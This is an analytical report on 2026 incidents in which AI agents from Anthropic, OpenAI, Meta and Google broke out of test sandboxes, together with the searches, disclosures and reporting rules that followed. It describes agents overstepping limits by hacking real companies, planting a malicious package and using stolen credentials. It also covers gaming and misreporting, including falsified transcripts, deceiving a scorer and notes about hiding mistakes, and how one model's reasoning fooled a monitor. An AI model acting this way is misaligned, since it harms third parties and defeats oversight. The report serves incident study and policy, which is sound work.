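According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the August technical report showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service, and investigators found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it.

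OpenAI then rebuilt the service, reported the flaw to the company that makes the service, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents reached the internet by another route.

OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the people leading the July response did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. They fixed the immediate flaw, much as the FAA had examined close encounters between aircraft near Washington one at a time. If OpenAI had understood the May events and disclosed them promptly, Anthropic could have started its own search about eight weeks earlier.

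### What Anthropic found

All the intrusions at Anthropic happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular, an outside vendor that also served other developers, had built. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were in fact online. The two searches described below eventually found four incidents:

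- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September account adds that it deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
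- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's ordinary checks had not found them either, although the earliest of the three it knew about then dated from April. A directed search found them in a day. This is stronger evidence that the disclosure made a difference than the two-day gap before the search.

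### How the searches worked

The first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which staff believed a model could have obtained internet access. It found incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare, because the sample may not include one and the reviewer may not recognise one that it does include. A random 10 per cent sample would have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs (1 − 0.9^6), and a 1 per cent sample about a 6 per cent chance.

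Anthropic's search missed the January incident because the AI agents it had used to save time left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic reported on 9 September that staff had found the set, which contained the incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization. Choosing transcripts by which tests might have been online was risky because the original fault was a mistaken belief about which tests were online.

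Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They included records from training and many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent.
2. Claude read those 9.2 million and looked for incidents.

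This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search greatly reduced the risk of an error of scope, but errors of detection were still possible, in which the search covers the right record but misses the incident in it. The first scan could discard a transcript that showed no obvious sign of internet access. It might also discard one in which agents secretly exchanged messages inside the company's own systems, as OpenAI's did in May, because that would not require internet access. In the second stage, the model could mistake an account of a break-in for part of an exercise.

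Anthropic has evidence that this second error is a real danger. It tested one of its existing monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's chain of thought and left only the commands and replies, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

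For the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged the incident only when it could see the reasoning, in which the model acknowledged the harm. A developer searching old transcripts should therefore probably read each suspicious one twice, with the reasoning and without it.

The transcript may also be wrong. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Even so, a reviewer would be safer comparing transcripts with network records that the model cannot access.

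### What a clean result can prove

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found any incident that existed. Anthropic's wider search passed one test by finding all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. A search that catches 80 per cent of incidents would find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4), and one that catches only half would do so about 6 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because staff already knew what they looked like when they designed the search.

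If the search catches 80 per cent of incidents, it would miss a single further incident 20 per cent of the time. It would miss all of three further incidents less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2^3), provided that each miss was independent. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that it did not have many more incidents of this kind, and weaker evidence that it had none. But the misses would not be independent if the three incidents shared a feature that the first scan could not detect, and the search would then miss them all.

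Anthropic looked for incidents at least as serious as those it already knew about, so the result does not rule out less serious ones. In a separate check of recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. A report covering only break-ins would have left out these near misses.

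METR (2026) also searched its own tests, because it runs the same kinds of models as the developers. On 31 August it announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. To judge how reassuring such a result is, readers need to know how many transcripts the organisation searched, how it chose them and whether its method could find a known incident.

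### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. On this account, the models attacked real companies mainly because Anthropic had told them everything was simulated. Its evidence was largely that the models wrote this in their reasoning.

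Anthropic's July explanation already did not fit one of the three incidents well, because Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. By 31 August Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two faults in the models' behaviour. In September it withdrew the July explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

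Anthropic now called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Several experiments on Mythos 5 supported the change:

- Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. They judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled about 1 per cent that way.
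- Anthropic restarted the model partway through the run after adding evidence that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent.
- Reminded to stay within the task's limits, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

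If a false belief had been the only cause, evidence against it should have made the model stop more often. But the belief may have played some part, because when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the live internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. It did look for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

The experiments have weaknesses too. Anthropic replayed only parts of the run, so some of the misbehaviour may have been the model continuing what it had done earlier in the transcript. Anthropic also relied on other models to grade the results. The September account adds a second cause, but the company still maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

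In July Anthropic noted that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model continued the attack in most replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The new explanation led Anthropic to look beyond the network setting and examine how it had trained Mythos 5. It found that it had left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It had suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees had preferred the version without them. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse, though it found no single root cause.

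The account of OpenAI's incident changed in a similar way. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for test answers. In August, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents already had the answers, because within four hours they had found a general way to produce them. But their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they were looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

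OpenAI published on the same day as METR and still called the search for solutions online a main cause, though it also described the agents' attempts to satisfy the scorer. Another developer that accepts the search for solutions as the explanation might only hide its answers better, while one that accepts METR's explanation would also search its records for models trying to tamper with the scoring.

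Both accounts say impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent), yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also searched millions of past training and test runs. In one of the training runs for the main model involved, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

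### Speed and accuracy

Anthropic made its disclosure seven days after starting its search and published its fuller assessment 41 days later. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after recognising it and published its technical report 36 days later.

Prompt notice mattered most to the affected organisations, which had not known that their systems were open to intruders. Anthropic identified the three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday. Arguably, a company whose credentials have been stolen should hear about it even over a weekend.

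The early disclosure also helped other developers. They needed only a few facts to start their own searches, mainly that tests everyone believed to be offline had been online. That part of the July account has remained accurate. If Anthropic had waited until it understood the models' behaviour, those developers would have heard six weeks later.

Because it was published early, the account undercounted the incidents and dated the earliest to April instead of January. The more serious error was in its explanation of the cause, which happened to reflect better on Anthropic's models than the correct one. A developer that accepted this explanation in July might have checked only its network settings. Anthropic had warned that the post reflected its understanding at the time, but it could have published the same facts on the same day and left the cause open.

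Anthropic had more time to prepare its September assessment than the July post, but still corrected two details the day after the assessment appeared. One was how long the harmful package had stayed online, which the assessment had given as 90 minutes but was actually under an hour. The July post's figure of roughly an hour was closer. Anthropic dated the corrections, so a developer that had relied on the earlier version could see what had changed.

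### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when OpenAI had an alert but let the test continue.

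OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate does not show how well they would detect a different one.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and training in its riskier environments, and used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the command runs. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is offline, watch the model in real time, and tell it "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence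 may turn out to be false.

Some of Anthropic's fixes address OpenAI's failure more than its own. Anthropic's models had used an open connection and did not need to break out of the sandbox, but Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had shown that it should strengthen the sandbox itself. In its new rules, Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.

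Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face and ran its own models through it. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. The copy was much simpler than the real incident, so the released models' results are only mildly reassuring. Still, using another company's disclosure this way lets a developer test for a failure that may not have happened yet, which it cannot do by searching old records.

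### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. METR described this analysis as often unreliable.

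OpenAI set the period under investigation, and METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore did not cover the May warnings or OpenAI's own response, and the public depends on OpenAI's account of both. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where noted.

METR took no payment for the analysis but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do it. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its drafting and editing had been influenced by a worry that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This is a weakness of voluntary investigations, since the investigator needs the company's goodwill to be invited again.

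The arrangement still produced findings that OpenAI had not published, including a different account of the agents' motives. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

Anthropic's agreement with METR appears broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR is also to examine the January incident, which Anthropic had not yet studied as closely as the others. In October, Anthropic separately gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents.

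## Late disclosures and incidents found by outsiders, August to September 2026

Anthropic's July intrusions all began in tests built by Irregular, an outside vendor. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also broken into real companies during Irregular's tests. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents within a week of Anthropic's disclosure. Google confirmed its own only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

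### One vendor and four developers

One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a name for the company and failed to notice that it matched a real web domain. They gave each model the name and the simulated company's addresses on Irregular's own network. In most runs the models stayed at those addresses, but in a handful they went to the real domain. Because the test machines were online, those models reached a real company and attacked it.

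On 27 July, Anthropic told the vendor, Irregular, about the fault it had found. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular then disabled the test, searched its logs, and told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models were also involved. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, argues that Anthropic was able to make its disclosures because it audited its own history and contacted the victims. The audit probably made OpenAI's disclosure possible too, since OpenAI based its account on Irregular's investigation.

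A shared vendor is well placed to find rare faults. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that commissioned 5,000 runs would have about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^5,000) of having an incident among them, so it would probably have nothing to find. A vendor with 20,000 runs from four such developers would have about an 86 per cent chance of having at least one. Once it found one, it could check every client's records for the same fault.

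But a vendor that finds a fault for its clients does not control when they disclose it:

| Date (2026) | Who learned of an incident | Who published |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular | |
| 28 July | The UK AI Security Institute detects an incident in its own tests | |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | |
| Late July | Irregular has told all the relevant developers, by its own account | |
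| 30 July | | Anthropic |
| 3 August | The UK institute tells OpenAI | |
| 4 August | | OpenAI and the UK institute |
| 5 August | | Meta |
| Later in August | | Irregular, without a count of incidents |
| 18 September | | Google, after a newspaper report |

The developers described similar events and explained them in slightly different ways:

| Developer | Days after Anthropic's disclosure | What its models did | Its explanation |
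|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | Broke into outside systems in four incidents, one of which it disclosed in September | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the machines online; it later added faults in the models' behaviour |
| OpenAI | 5 | Exploited a basic flaw in a real website, then found and used credentials for it | A misconfigured test, and a made-up name that matched a real domain |
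| Meta | 6 | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 50 | Guessed passwords in one case, and used credentials from a public repository in two others | It worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's process |

In a short statement, Meta compared its incident with ones that other companies had already reported. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also cites a report by The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the other company's internal environment.

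Meta blamed Irregular for the mistake, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding on both sides. A person familiar with the matter supported Anthropic's version, telling Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that tests of this type typically have internet access. If that account is right, each developer would need to check what it had agreed with every other vendor, in addition to correcting the one setting.

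### Google's seven weeks

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's incidents happened in May. Its Gemini model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini broke into three companies' systems and stopped each time it identified the company as real. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said her team had contacted the affected organisations.

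In the remarks Sabin quotes, Adkins does not explain why Google waited. The company may have been investigating, or worried about lawsuits. It may also have thought the incidents were minor because the model stopped by itself. If Irregular told Google by the end of July, Google knew for at least 49 days before it spoke publicly.

The delay probably did little harm to other developers' searches, because Anthropic had already disclosed the fault and Irregular had already told the affected companies. It mainly hurt people trying to judge how common such incidents were, who throughout August could count only three developers instead of four.

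They also lost a useful comparison of how different models behave when they discover that an exercise is real, which the same vendor's faulty tests had produced by accident. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, sees the case as more about managing a supplier than about what models can do. Irregular similarly sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour, because the real domain was poorly protected and most frontier models would have found it easy to exploit. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but they differed in restraint. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as real in four runs and carried on. Researchers could learn a good deal from comparing the transcripts, but the developers have not published them in full.

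### Criticism of Irregular's statement

In early August, reporters asked Irregular, which was best placed to know, whether the fault had affected any clients besides the three already public. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and gave no further details. Irregular says it had notified every relevant developer by then.

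Irregular published its findings later that month. It wrote in the opening summary that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it wrote that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Only the second description was accurate, because Google had not yet commented. A reader who stopped at the summary would have expected no more companies to come forward.

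Irregular may not have been free to name Google, since testing contracts often include confidentiality terms. It could have said that the list was incomplete without naming anyone, but there are so few frontier developers that reporters would quickly have guessed which one was missing.

Security experts also objected to other parts of the post. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who said the post contained "a lot of marketing spin" and no claims that an outside reader could test. Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, dates for its repairs or the names of the people responsible for them. It argued that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward replied that a shared cause does not make several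 break-ins a single incident.

Woodward is right about this. An engineer repairing the test needs to know how many faults it had, but assessing the damage requires the number of break-ins and victims. The developers' own figures add up to nine incidents (four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta), but some may have involved the same victim, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain. The companies haven't published enough to work out the number of victims.

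The single-issue account also leaves out part of what Anthropic found. Irregular's post deals mainly with the badly chosen company name, which does not explain the harmful package one of Anthropic's models published or the mass scan another ran.

Woodward also complained that Irregular gave three incompatible reasons for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and people continually registering new domains. The first two are compatible, since a hurried engineer is more likely to miss an obscure domain. The third matters more, because if the domain already existed when Irregular designed the test, the original mistake was an inadequate first check, and checking for new domains before each run would not have addressed it.

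Irregular states in the post that it ensured the affected third parties were notified, so The Record seems mistaken in reporting that Irregular did not say whether anyone had notified them. Irregular did not say when they were notified or how many there were. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also found few details about the repairs.

Irregular's most useful suggestion is that vendors and developers agree in advance on how they will exchange transcripts after an incident. This would save time, and a company that has to negotiate over confidential material during an investigation will probably share less of it.

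### The UK institute's own tests

The Record contrasted Irregular's post with a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) names the models, gives the number of incidents and describes the institute's mistakes. AISI published it on 4 August, a week after detecting the problem.

AISI had asked seven models to break into simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

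Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how the models would compare elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

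In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

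AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going outside the permitted networks. Nobody had told the agents what they could not do with the internet connection. These causes do not explain everything, because some agents misbehaved even when they had all they needed to solve the task properly.

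AISI caught the activity partly by luck. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

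Internet access was intentional in AISI's test, unlike in Irregular's, so a developer that searched its old records only for tests that should have been offline would have missed this incident. A better search would look for anything a model did to a real person or system that its task did not authorise.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. One developer's records might not have been enough to explain what happened. OpenAI would have seen its model use a token of unknown origin, and the other developer would have seen its model leave one behind. AISI could connect the two events because it had both sets of transcripts.

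AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. It was also auditing its past tests for similar behaviour and planning an independent review by METR. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* includes the case in a growing list, alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, AISI's review began with its own alarm rather than another organisation's disclosure.

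### The German wiki

In early September, safety researchers and journalists revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. The company's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, much as they had used an internal service before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

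OpenAI seems to have treated the wiki as a research finding. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a company statement that it needed standards for sharing misalignment incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A property is a general tendency, such as how often a model lies in a certain kind of test. Researchers can reasonably take months to measure a property and try to explain it before they publish. An incident happens at a particular time and may affect someone who needs to know about it immediately.

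OpenAI was in the habit of publishing the first kind of finding but had no rule for the second. It conceded that, without a systematic approach, its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The wiki was also easy to misclassify because it wasn't clearly a security breach or an obvious case of serious harm. Staff who already knew that agents passed messages to each other may have seen it as another example of something they were studying.

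This explains the silence but does not justify it very well. The agents had acted on somebody else's site, so the incident no longer concerned only OpenAI's researchers. Other developers could also have used the information at once. Anyone with transcripts can search them for agents that write to public pages, even before they can fully explain why agents do it.

OpenAI also took a large risk of being found out, because the wiki full of messages was public, whereas outsiders can't see an internal training fault. Because it waited, the company had to explain its silence as well as the incident.

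### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI promised to write a standard within weeks, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with its first six reports. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) gives examples of what qualifies, including new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with each other or evade oversight. Behaviour can qualify even if it caused no harm, and OpenAI says it will favour disclosure even when it is unsure how much a case matters. The framework therefore covers near misses and some hazards, which most of the reporting laws leave out.

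Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

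An employee who wants a case disclosed and loses the argument can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but can withhold details for legal or security reasons.

The first two deadlines are fairly short. Twelve business days is at least 16 calendar days, about the same as California's 15-day limit for far more serious events. But the incidents that caused the most concern over the summer would probably have gone on the slowest track, because they involved third parties: Hugging Face, the companies that Irregular's tests exposed, and the German wiki. Early notice matters most in such cases, but OpenAI says only that it "may" give it.

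The six reports are more specific than most earlier disclosures, and each gives another developer something to search for:

| What OpenAI's models did | What another developer could look for |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra model wrote instructions to ignore its developer into 27 summaries of its own work | Commands in notes that should contain only facts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left itself notes about hiding mistakes and inventing missing data | Notes that tell a model what not to mention |
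| A model searched GitHub for leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures for a California county | Searches for credentials, and figures without a source |
| Models uploaded data and an image to public websites to obtain a citation or an image search | Uploads that the user did not request |
| Agents in separate training samples exchanged messages through an internal software store | Files that one run wrote and another read |
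| Agents with instructions to use only local files uploaded a workbook so that other agents could fetch it | Public uploads during tasks limited to local files |

The first case involves the summaries a model writes when a task is too long for it to keep in view. The model continues from the summary, so an instruction in it can affect everything the model does afterwards. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one case in which the model told itself that it felt "no obligation to be subservient". An OpenAI researcher called 27 cases relatively infrequent. Outsiders cannot check this without the total number of summaries, since 27 would be alarming in a thousand but might be mostly a curiosity in ten million.

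OpenAI says the reports describe behaviour it observed in the last six months, but the earliest example dates from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. These can both be true if nobody noticed the October case until the spring. The new deadlines would then have shortened only part of the delay, because they start only when an employee flags a case.

The main criticism is that OpenAI alone chooses what to publish. Forlini points out that a voluntary framework lets the company conceal cases. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process "remains internal and voluntary". But Su also called it a step in the right direction and thought it might push other developers to do the same.

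The appeal to senior leadership is weak. If Reuters is right, those leaders already knew about the wiki and said nothing, so an employee who appealed to them would have been asking the same people to change their minds. An appeal to an outside body would be stronger. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, the six reports are evidence of six incidents but give little indication of how many others occurred.

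Even so, the framework probably makes silence riskier for OpenAI, because it has now published deadlines that journalists can hold it to. If another wiki turns up and OpenAI has known about it for a month, it can no longer blame the lack of a process.

### How the reporting laws applied

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during these events, and it seems to have required almost no reports about them. State officials reportedly thought that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. That is hard to dispute on most of the definition, since nobody died or was injured and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

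The part of the law about models that deceive their developer is more open to interpretation. It might cover the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified before the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to itself about hiding mistakes also look like deception, and they came from ordinary training, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not obviously apply. Either case would count only if the deception showed a "materially greater" catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

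The other incidents fit the state law even less well. AISI is not a developer, so the law does not require it to report what it saw. The Mythos 5 agent deceived strangers on GitHub, but the law concerns deception of the developer. No one has reported that the German wiki incident involved deceiving the developer.

OpenAI did notify the EU, whose code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches and so applies more naturally to a break-in that injures nobody. But The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither the code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. A developer that reads the code narrowly could therefore conclude that it didn't have to report the wiki, as OpenAI's staff seem to have concluded before the story broke.

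Google's case shows how little outsiders can learn about compliance. The public heard nothing until September, but Google could have met the EU code's five-day deadline with a confidential report in early August, or it could have told nobody. When The Record reported on Irregular's post in August, neither Irregular nor the three clients then known had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

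Other laws, such as those on computer misuse or data protection, may matter more to the victims. A company might have a claim under them if a model entered its systems without permission, and prosecutors might also investigate. The Record could not establish whether any authority had opened an investigation.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about its sandboxes, its monitoring and how it decides to lower a model's safeguards for a test. The office had to rely on Meta's disclosure and press coverage for the basic facts. A mandatory report with a causal analysis would have given it a better starting point, but California requires only a short description, even for events that must be reported.

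### A growing backlog and a second pause

By September, tens of thousands of episodes were reportedly under review. Automatic searches flag many harmless transcripts, so an episode under review may not be an incident. But if only 1 per cent of 20,000 episodes deserved disclosure, that would still mean 200 reports, more than 30 times as many as OpenAI published in its first batch. Staff would have to decide which episodes to investigate first, and their choice would affect what other developers learned to look for.

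OpenAI also paused training for a second time in September. The first pause, in the summer, stopped training of its Astra model for two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath at the time that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi. A pause gives staff time to search old records before a new model learns from the same faulty tasks. The developer also loses time against its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep the next search short.

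## Proposals for a dependable system, September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, each developer decided for itself whether to search its old records and what to publish. From September, researchers, legislators, governments and the developers themselves proposed ways to make these searches and disclosures more dependable. Most of the proposals would bring more incidents to somebody's attention. None appears to require a developer to search its own records when a competitor discloses a fault, although a few could with small changes.

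### GovAI's seven recommendations

The broadest proposal is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation. It came out on 18 September, the day Google confirmed its incidents. Kara wants American states and the EU to change their reporting rules in seven ways:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
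3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent behind it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours that reward early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Counting near misses would make the most difference in the American states, where laws already cover internal testing, but mostly for events involving death, injury or enormous damage. Near misses are hard to define, however. Officials would probably want to know that a model had tried to log in to a stranger's server, but not that it had loaded a forbidden web page. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. Four years after Congress passed it, the US still had no settled definition of a reportable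 incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Independent investigators would also be in a stronger position than METR was in August, when OpenAI set the period under investigation. Kara says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An investigator with a legal mandate could have asked who at OpenAI saw the warnings in May.

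Better tracing would help victims. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, and a week passed after the break-in before OpenAI connected the attack to its agent. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agent, it might have called OpenAI at once. A label an agent attaches to its own messages would not be enough, since some of OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify their transcripts. The developer would have to add the label somewhere the agent cannot reach, and even that might fail once an agent was running commands on someone else's machine.

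Rules on keeping data would make later searches possible. Developers probably have less reason to worry about the cost of storage than about lawsuits, in which old transcripts can be used as evidence, and the privacy of any customers whose data the transcripts contain. If an average transcript took up one megabyte, the 481 million that Anthropic searched would fill 481 terabytes, which would cost about $10,000 a month to store with a commercial cloud provider.

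The safe harbour depends on the wider duty that Kara recommends, since without a duty there is no penalty to reduce. A trial is unlikely to prove statistically that safe harbours work, because there are so few frontier developers, but officials could compare how many days developers took to report before and after the trial began.

The recommendation on repairs and lessons comes closest to what INPO does for nuclear plants, but it doesn't require developers that receive a lesson to look for the fault in their own systems. A legislature could add that duty fairly easily, for example by giving each recipient 30 days to state which records it searched, how it searched and what it found.

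### Warner's July bill

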